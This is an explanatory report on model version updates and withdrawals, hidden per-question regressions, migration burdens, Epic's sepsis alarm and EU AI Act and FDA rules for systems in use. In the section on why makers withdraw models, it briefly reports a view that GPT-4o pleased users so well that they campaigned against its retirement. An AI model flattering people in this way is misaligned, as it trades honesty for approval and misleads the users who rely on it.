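An improvement in the average can also hide answers that got worse. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 test questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably changed if the difference in the success rate was statistically significant and at least 20 percentage points. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average rose on all three tests:

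| Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |

To check whether chance could explain these changes, the researchers shuffled the answers between the two models 1,000 times and repeated the analysis. In at least 95% of the shuffles, no question counted as reliably changed. But they had chosen tests on which the models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, and fewer answers would probably change on tasks that a model nearly always gets right.

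The next upgrade, to GPT-5.6 Sol, lowered the instruction-following score by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points under looser marking, which ignores small differences in format. A person might not notice the difference, but a program that expects a date or code in an exact format could reject the answers.

The study needed 135,000 requests and took two weeks. A hospital with fewer test questions could finish sooner, but asking each question only once would be unreliable. Xu and Wu cite an earlier study of smaller models in which single answers missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that had not.

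There is no easy way to find only the answers that will get worse when a new model replaces an old one. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested measures such as a model's confidence in its answers. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the probabilities that the old and new models assigned to answers worked better for harder mathematics and code. Customers can make this comparison only before the old model is withdrawn, because it requires both models.

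### What a customer has to redo

When a hosted model is replaced, the prompts usually need work first. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the developers of Tursio, a business search product, changed their prompts for GPT-4.1. The new model followed instructions more literally than its predecessors and was less likely to infer unstated rules, so the developers had to state those rules explicitly. They also built a set of tests for later changes. Another change will be needed by January 2027, when OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1.

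The customer's code may also need changes. Programmers used to make a model's answers more repeatable by setting its "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero. Anthropic's latest API version rejects that setting, and Google has deprecated it. Customers who relied on it have to find another method.

Some customers also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. OpenAI withdraws fine-tuned versions along with the models they are based on. Fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o will stop working on 14 January 2027, eight days after OpenAI stops letting its remaining fine-tuning customers create new ones on its self-service platform. A hospital that trained GPT-4o on its own letters will have to use a longer prompt instead or repeat the training with another supplier.

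Customers may even have to move their tests. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the end date for its tools for storing prompts and evaluating models, and told customers to keep their prompts in their own code and move their tests to another product, Promptfoo. Prompts, test cases and results are safer if customers keep them in their own files from the start.

The evidence behind an approval also goes out of date. If a hospital told its regulator that a system built on GPT-4o missed 2% of urgent letters, it needs a new figure for GPT-6 Luna, the replacement OpenAI recommends, whether or not the law requires a new approval. A bank that has independent validators check its models faces the same work, even though American supervisors have excluded generative AI from their guidance.

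OpenAI advises customers to send representative requests to both models and compare the answers, speed and cost before switching. This is a smaller version of the weather service's parallel running. Customers should also save the old model's answers, because nobody outside the company may be able to reproduce them once the model is withdrawn. With 50 saved answers to each of 300 test questions, a hospital could compare every later model with the one it originally approved. If it compared each model only with the previous one, it could miss a large total loss built up from small declines over seven changes.

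### Why makers withdraw models

Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones. A hosted model takes up computing capacity even when few people use it, and new models need the same machines. Google also cited capacity when it limited the Gemini 2.5 models in September. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI gave other reasons in 2025 for retiring a group of older models. It wanted to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model, and fewer people were using the old ones.

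Safety is another reason to withdraw older models, since both OpenAI and Anthropic describe their newer ones as safer. This reason is strongest for models that people talk to every day. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when GPT-5 came out, then restored it after paying users objected. OpenAI (2026) explains that some of them preferred GPT-4o and wanted more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT permanently on 13 February 2026. VentureBeat reported one view that the campaign to save GPT-4o was itself evidence of a problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement.

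That argument hardly applies to a program that sorts letters, and OpenAI kept GPT-4o available through its API for another 11 months. Switching models can be the larger risk for a customer like the hospital, which knows the old model's mistakes and has arranged its work around them.

Other users object that the replacement lacks something they need. In the Google developer forum thread *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"*, one person said that founders, teams and copywriters relied heavily on the model. Another complained that the newer models did not offer web search on the free plan.

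Anthropic lists the disadvantages of retiring models. Customers have to migrate, researchers lose a model they were studying, and there are risks to safety and possibly to the models' welfare. These are good reasons to keep old models somewhere, but a maker with limited capacity has to weigh a hospital that wants an old model for ten years against customers who want the new one today.

### Ways to keep an old model

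Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights for the long term. This could let it bring a model back for research or an investigation, and the company hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. But it gives no date and does not promise customers access, so the preserved weights do not help a hospital whose requests fail on 30 November.

The commitment also includes interviewing models before they retire and keeping the transcripts. Anthropic reports that in a trial with Claude Sonnet 3.6, the model's responses included a request for more support for users who valued a particular model. The company then published a support page for them. The page may make switching models easier for individuals, but it doesn't reduce the testing a hospital has to do.

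Customers can sometimes pay to keep using a model after its shutdown date. OpenAI may sell them dedicated capacity, and AWS allows them to arrange access privately with the model's maker. Neither company publishes a price or a maximum period, so a customer that needs extended access should negotiate it before building the system.

A long-term support version is a release that a software company agrees to maintain for a stated number of years. The retirement pages of these makers and resellers list no language model on those terms. The nearest equivalent is Microsoft's extended support for fine-tuned models. Microsoft's schedule keeps existing fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o running until 1 October 2027, a year after it retires the original. Current customers can also keep training new versions, according to the company's blog post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*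 (davevoutila, 2026). The 2027 date gives GPT-4o a life of just over three years, much longer than most models get but far short of ten.

Another possible remedy is escrow. The maker deposits a copy of the model with a third party, which releases it to customers after an agreed event, such as the maker going bankrupt or withdrawing the model. Businesses already use escrow for ordinary software. With a leading language model, the maker would be trusting an outsider with one of its most valuable assets, and a theft could make the model available to anyone. An escrow agreement that covers only the weights would not be enough for a customer such as a hospital, which would also need suitable machines, the software that runs the model, and people who understand both.

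Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, avoid some of these problems because their makers publish the weights for anyone to download. A customer that keeps its own copy can run the same version for as long as it has working hardware, and the maker can't withdraw it.

Using an open-weight model through a cloud service does not give that protection. On 30 September 2026 AWS began the notice period for 26 models, including versions of Llama 3 and 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemma 3. They leave the service on 30 March 2027. Customers can keep running them after that date only if they have found another host or set up their own machines.

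Owning a copy also lets a customer skip a bad version. In Yu and colleagues' test with the question-based prompt, agreement with the human judges fell from 47.9% with Qwen2.5-7B to 15.2% with Qwen3-8B, then rose to 56.4% with Qwen3.5-9B. A customer with its own copy of Qwen2.5-7B could have kept using it until Qwen3.5-9B came out, whereas someone using a hosted service that replaced each version with the next would have had to use Qwen3-8B or find another supplier.

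A hospital that runs its own copy takes on work the maker used to do. It has to replace old machines, keep the surrounding software secure, and check whether the model still suits new kinds of letters, new drugs and new hospital procedures. Because the weights stay fixed while the letters change, accuracy can drift, as it did with the surgical scores. A frozen model can also keep known faults for years, as the weather service's NGM did. Forced migration at least makes a hospital test its system every year or two. Without it, the hospital has to schedule those tests itself and keep someone on staff who knows how to do them.

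## Laws for AI systems that outlast their developers

A hospital that runs its own copy of a language model has to schedule its own tests. Hundreds of American hospitals have been in a similar position since 2018 with a much simpler program, a sepsis alarm that Epic Systems supplies with its patient-record software. The program calculates a risk score from a patient's data, and a high score warns staff that the patient may be developing sepsis.

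### The sepsis alarm

The first version was a logistic regression with the same weights in every hospital. Epic tested it at three sites and reported a C-statistic between 0.76 and 0.83.

Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the Epic Sepsis Model on their own patients. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports that discrimination and calibration were both poor across 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. The C-statistic was 0.63, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. With an alert at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%), of which only 843, about one in eight, involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 stays with sepsis, 67% of all cases.

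Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis, because Epic had counted cases by billing codes. One of the researchers said in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that billing codes alone were too imprecise to mean much to a hospital. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could give a high score to a patient whom a doctor was already treating.

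Other hospitals had similar trouble. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and found a C-statistic of 0.65. Results ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, cancer patients and patients with several illnesses (University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*).

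Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses many small decision trees instead of one regression, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. To compare them, the researchers set each system's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

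| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-statistic | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the alarm catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged visits that involved sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site, where the old version's C-statistics ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But the thresholds differ so much between sites that a hospital can't safely use another's threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases.

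The last row covers patients who already had sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count came back. The researchers left them out because Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, the remaining patients made up 70% of all sepsis cases, so 60% of them is about 42% of the total. An early warning could not have done much for people who arrived with sepsis, but a hospital would be wrong to read the 60% as a share of all its cases.

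An alert can also make its own prediction look correct, because the researchers counted a case of sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt those orders. They found no change in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely.

Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, avoided this problem by testing the new version before using it. From March to August 2024 the program scored every adult patient every 15 minutes, but clinicians didn't see the scores. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores with three standard definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, the C-statistic was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, and the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. A hospital that monitors the alarm therefore has to keep to one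 definition, or a change in how it counts sepsis will look like drift. The researchers found no drift, but the test lasted less than six months, which is a short time to look for it.

### Who was supposed to check it

Epic tested the first version of its alarm before hospitals relied on it, but each hospital was responsible for checking whether it worked there. Wong and colleagues say that health systems commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients. University researchers voluntarily carried out the evaluations that exposed the first version's flaws. An Epic spokesperson told Vaidya, a health technology reporter for TechTarget, that the company already advises customers to validate and customise its models locally.

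That division of labour works for a large teaching hospital with statisticians. A small hospital may have nobody who can do the analysis, and a supplier's advice doesn't oblige it to find someone.

Organisations have also been slow to switch off the first version. In May 2025, according to Dutta and colleagues, 125 organisations were using it and 78 were using its successor. By August, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first. By then the successor was nearly three years old, and the study that found the first version inadequate was four years old.

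### What Europe will require of a system in use

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest attempt so far to write such checks into law. Its strictest duties cover two groups of "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses such as hiring, credit scoring, and pricing life and health insurance, and Annex I covers products, including medical devices, that already need an outside safety assessment. A sepsis alarm sold in Europe would probably fall under Annex I as a medical device. It is debatable whether a fixed formula like EuroSCORE counts as an AI system, because the Act's definition requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs.

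Under the EU AI Act, the provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72* reproduces this rule on monitoring after sale, which is meant to let providers learn from use and correct faults in time (*Recital 155* in the Act's preamble). Where relevant, providers should also look at how the system interacts with other AI systems.

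For the sepsis alarm, the provider would need each hospital's scores and a record of which patients developed sepsis. Under the Act, deployers "may" provide such data. They must monitor the system according to its instructions and inform the provider where relevant, but a hospital with strict privacy rules could still decline to share patient records.

The EU's original AI Act required the Commission to set a mandatory template for providers' monitoring plans. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, makes the template voluntary so that companies can fit the plan to their organisation. The Commission must publish the template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties for high-risk systems begin.

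High-risk systems must also record their operation automatically. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, these logs must be kept for at least six months. That is ample for checking sepsis predictions, since sepsis develops within days. It takes years to find out whether a credit score was right, so a lender that deletes its logs after six months can no longer match old scores with defaults. The Act also requires logs to be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose, which ought to mean years for a credit score, but it gives no figure.

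### Ten years of documents

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18* sets out how long the provider must keep a system's technical documentation, its quality procedures and its declaration that the system complies. The period ends ten years after the system went on the market or into service. Providers that are banks keep the technical documents under financial law instead.

Ten years is a short time to keep the file, given how long older scores have stayed in use. The IRS was still using rules from 2001 when GAO asked for the reasons behind them in 2024. If a provider sells a hiring tool in January 2028, it may destroy the file in January 2038, even if employers go on using the tool until 2050. The provider also keeps the file for the authorities, so an employer has no right to it under this rule, even to find out why the tool weighs a career gap so heavily.

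If a provider goes bankrupt or closes before the ten-year period for keeping documents ends, the member state where it was established must have its own rules for keeping them available to the authorities. These rules cover only the documents, and nobody inherits the duty to monitor or repair the system.

Suppose a company sells a sepsis alarm to 30 hospitals in 2029 and closes in 2032. In 2034, one of the hospitals notices that false alarms have doubled, and its statistician works out a recalibration. Under the EU AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. If the recalibration counts as a substantial modification, the hospital has to assess the whole system against the Act's requirements, using documentation held by an authority. The Act requires the original provider to cooperate with the new one, and the 2026 amendment added fines for refusing, but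 a dissolved company can't cooperate or pay a fine. The hospital's cheapest lawful option may be to switch the alarm off, or to leave it uncorrected and warn nurses about the false alarms.

### Systems already on the market

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were late, and the July amendment postponed them. It also kept an exemption for systems that are already in use. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* has the consolidated text, from which the dates are:

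| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| New, for a use listed in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| New, in a product covered by Annex I | From 2 August 2028 |
| Older, intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| Older part of one of the large EU databases, such as those for visas and border control | By 31 December 2030 |
| Any other older system | Only after a significant change to its design |

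A system is "older" if it was on the market or in service before the duties for its group began. The cut-off for the EU databases is 2 August 2027. The Act's bans on certain practices apply to systems of any age.

According to the amendment's preamble, the exemption also covers units sold after the date, with no extra requirements, if the provider lawfully sold a unit of the same type and model before it and the design stays the same. A company that sells its first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 could sell an identical copy in 2035. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, told Tech Policy Press that such a system "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" unless somebody substantially alters it, as quoted in Daily AI Bites' *EU AI Act Delays Create Regulatory Gray Zone*.

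### Why a provider might leave an old system alone

Under Recital 177 of the Act, a "significant change" is in substance the same as a "substantial modification", a term the Act defines for newer systems. Both terms mean a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose.

A hypothetical company puts a tool for ranking job applicants on the market in 2026. By 2031 the tool has drifted and favours applicants whose work histories resemble those of 2024.

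1. The tool is exempt, so the company has no duty under the Act to monitor it and may never discover the drift.
2. If an employer complains, the company can refit the weights on recent applicants for €20,000 in staff time.
3. Before doing so, it has to judge whether the refit is a significant change. If it is, the tool loses its exemption.
4. The company would then need documentation, risk management and monitoring for the whole tool, and a first assessment of whether it complies. Say this costs €400,000.
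5. If the company leaves the tool unchanged, it owes nothing under the Act.

A refit that would keep €100,000 of business is worth doing at €20,000 but not at €420,000. The added cost is much smaller for a newer tool. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that under EU product rules, a provider need not repeat tests on parts that a modification doesn't affect. The owner of an exempt tool has no earlier tests under the Act to reuse. CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and the series that includes this paper had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

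A refit that barely alters the rankings is easy to defend as maintenance, but one that corrects a serious fault changes many results, so it looks more like a significant change. A company could reply that it has only reduced the risk. The Commission's general guide to product rules partly supports this, since it treats software updates as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. But the guide isn't binding, and a cautious lawyer may still advise against changing the tool.

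CERRE describes several borderline cases of substantial modification. In one, a personnel department retrains its tool on the latest twelve months of applications, and accuracy shifts slightly between groups. In another, a department adjusts the scoring weights through the supplier's settings page, without new code or data. CERRE doesn't say that either is clearly a substantial modification, and it asks for lists of examples that do and don't qualify. Medical device regulators already have such examples, with a flowchart, for a similar transitional rule.

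The exemption also favors companies that own their models over those that rent them. If a hiring tool runs on a hosted language model that the provider withdraws after 16 months, the company has to switch models, and CERRE lists replacing the underlying model as a change that could be substantial. A tool with its own frozen weights can keep its exemption for decades.

Other laws limit the damage in some fields. The medical device rules still require monitoring of a European sepsis alarm that is exempt from the AI Act. A hiring tool has no equivalent regulator, so the incentive to leave it unchanged is stronger.

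### The case for sparing old systems

In Recital 177, EU lawmakers defend the exemption on grounds of legal certainty, time to adapt and continuity of use. A company that lawfully sold a system in 2024 could not have known every rule that would apply in 2028, and neither could its customers.

Retrofitting can also be impossible. A provider has to document the data behind its model, but the people who assembled that data may have left years before, as the people who chose the IRS's rules had. If the law then required the provider to withdraw the system, its users would have to manage without it, as English GPs did when EMIS temporarily disabled QRISK2. Withdrawing thousands of systems on one day would do real harm.

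These are good reasons not to demand full compliance at once, but weaker reasons for a permanent exemption. Lawmakers decided, "in light of public accountability", that systems for public authorities can meet the requirements by August 2030, and it is hard to see why a private employer's tool would need an indefinite exemption. Monitoring is also the easiest duty to add to an old system, because the provider can compare scores with outcomes without altering the system's design or reconstructing its history. The Act could have exempted old systems from the assessment and still required their providers to monitor them.

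### Planning changes in advance

For new systems, the Act offers a way to repair a model without a fresh assessment. Under Recital 128, a change that may affect a system's compliance generally makes it a new system that needs a new assessment. But if a system keeps learning in use, the provider can describe the changes in advance and have them assessed at the start. Changes within those limits then don't count as substantial. Providers therefore have a reason to plan for a wide range of changes, and CERRE notes that the breadth of the first assessment determines how much work others have to do later.

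In December 2022, the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to approve planned changes to a medical device along with the device itself. In its December 2024 guidance, the agency asks manufacturers for a description of each change, a protocol for developing and testing it, and an assessment of its benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

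A plan for a sepsis alarm might let the maker refit the weights once a year on the latest 12 months of visits. The maker would test the new weights on another three months of visits and release them only if the C-statistic had not fallen and the alarm still caught at least 60% of cases. If the new weights failed the test, hospitals would keep the old ones. The plan would not cover adding a new input, which could need a new application.

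This removes much of the incentive to leave a model alone, but it permits updates without requiring the maker to do them. A company with an approved plan for yearly refits may never refit its model.

The FDA has been less definite about checking performance in use. Makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and the agency can order further studies of some devices. But a score that slowly becomes less accurate may not cause any event that people would recognise as reportable. In January 2025, after many years of approving AI devices, the FDA published draft guidance that encouraged their makers to plan for monitoring. In September it asked the public how to measure performance in real use and detect drift.

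An approved change to one system can also disrupt another that nobody has altered. CERRE describes a hospital with four AI systems from different suppliers. One estimates a patient's risk of dying after surgery, and a ward alarm uses that estimate to decide how sensitive to be. Suppose the alarm watches patients closely if their estimated risk is above 5%. The supplier of the risk model correctly recalibrates it, and a patient's estimate falls from 8% to 3%. The patient is as ill as before, but the alarm now needs worse readings before it sounds, because its maker set the 5% cut-off for the old estimates. Another system uses the alarm's output to allocate beds, so the error affects bed allocation too.

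The recalibration is probably not a substantial modification, since its supplier planned it, and the other suppliers changed nothing. Monitoring that covers interactions between systems could catch the problem, but only the hospital has the data from all four. Canada's bank supervisor wants banks that retire a model to take steps such as listing its dependencies and warning their owners. Those steps would be useful here for an ordinary update.

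### Support with an end date

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets a minimum support period for software and connected devices. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. As adopted in 2024, it requires manufacturers to fix security weaknesses for a period that reflects how long people are likely to use the product. That period must be at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. Buyers must be able to see the month and year in which support will end.

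The act also requires a manufacturer that is closing down and will no longer be able to meet its duties to tell the authorities and, as far as possible, its users before it stops operating. This notice gives customers time to look for a replacement, which the AI Act's rule on documents does not.

But the support this law requires covers only security. The manufacturer must fix a flaw that lets attackers alter a credit score, but has no duty under this law to act if the score overestimates defaults by half. The act also excludes medical devices, which have their own rules, so it would not cover a sepsis alarm that counts as one.

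The EU's Cyber Resilience Act defines a substantial modification much as the AI Act does, and the Commission's draft guidance applies that definition to software updates. According to CERRE, an update counts as a substantial modification if it brings risks that the first assessment did not anticipate, such as a new kind of attack. CERRE suggests using the same method for AI systems.

### What the laws leave out

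None of these laws sets a date after which a predictive system must stop running. The AI Act comes closest, since it requires instructions for use to state a system's expected lifetime and the maintenance it needs, and certificates from outside assessors last four or five years before renewal. But most systems in Annex III don't need an outside assessor, so they have no certificate to renew, and a hospital or employer can keep using a system after its stated lifetime has passed. The Cyber Resilience Act's end date applies to the manufacturer's support, and the product can keep running after that support ends. An FDA-approved change plan doesn't set an expiry date for the device either.

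The AI Act preserves a failed provider's documents and the Cyber Resilience Act gives users a warning, but neither requires the company to arrange for a successor to take over the model, the test data and the monitoring. American insurance regulators do have such an arrangement, in the state guaranty associations that took over Penn Treaty's policies. It works because the associations can charge other insurers for the cost. AI suppliers have no similar system for sharing costs.

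The third omission is funding for outcome data. The AI Act makes the provider responsible for monitoring, so a solvent provider has to pay for it. For the sepsis alarm, the cost is modest because hospitals already record who develops sepsis, and the provider only needs to extract the records and agree on a definition with them. For a hiring tool, the most important outcomes are missing because nobody observes how rejected applicants would have done the job. An employer could find out by interviewing a random sample of the people the tool ranked low and hiring some of them, much as the IRS audits some returns at random. The Act's general duty to collect relevant data doesn't clearly extend that far, and it falls on the provider, although the employer would bear most of the cost.
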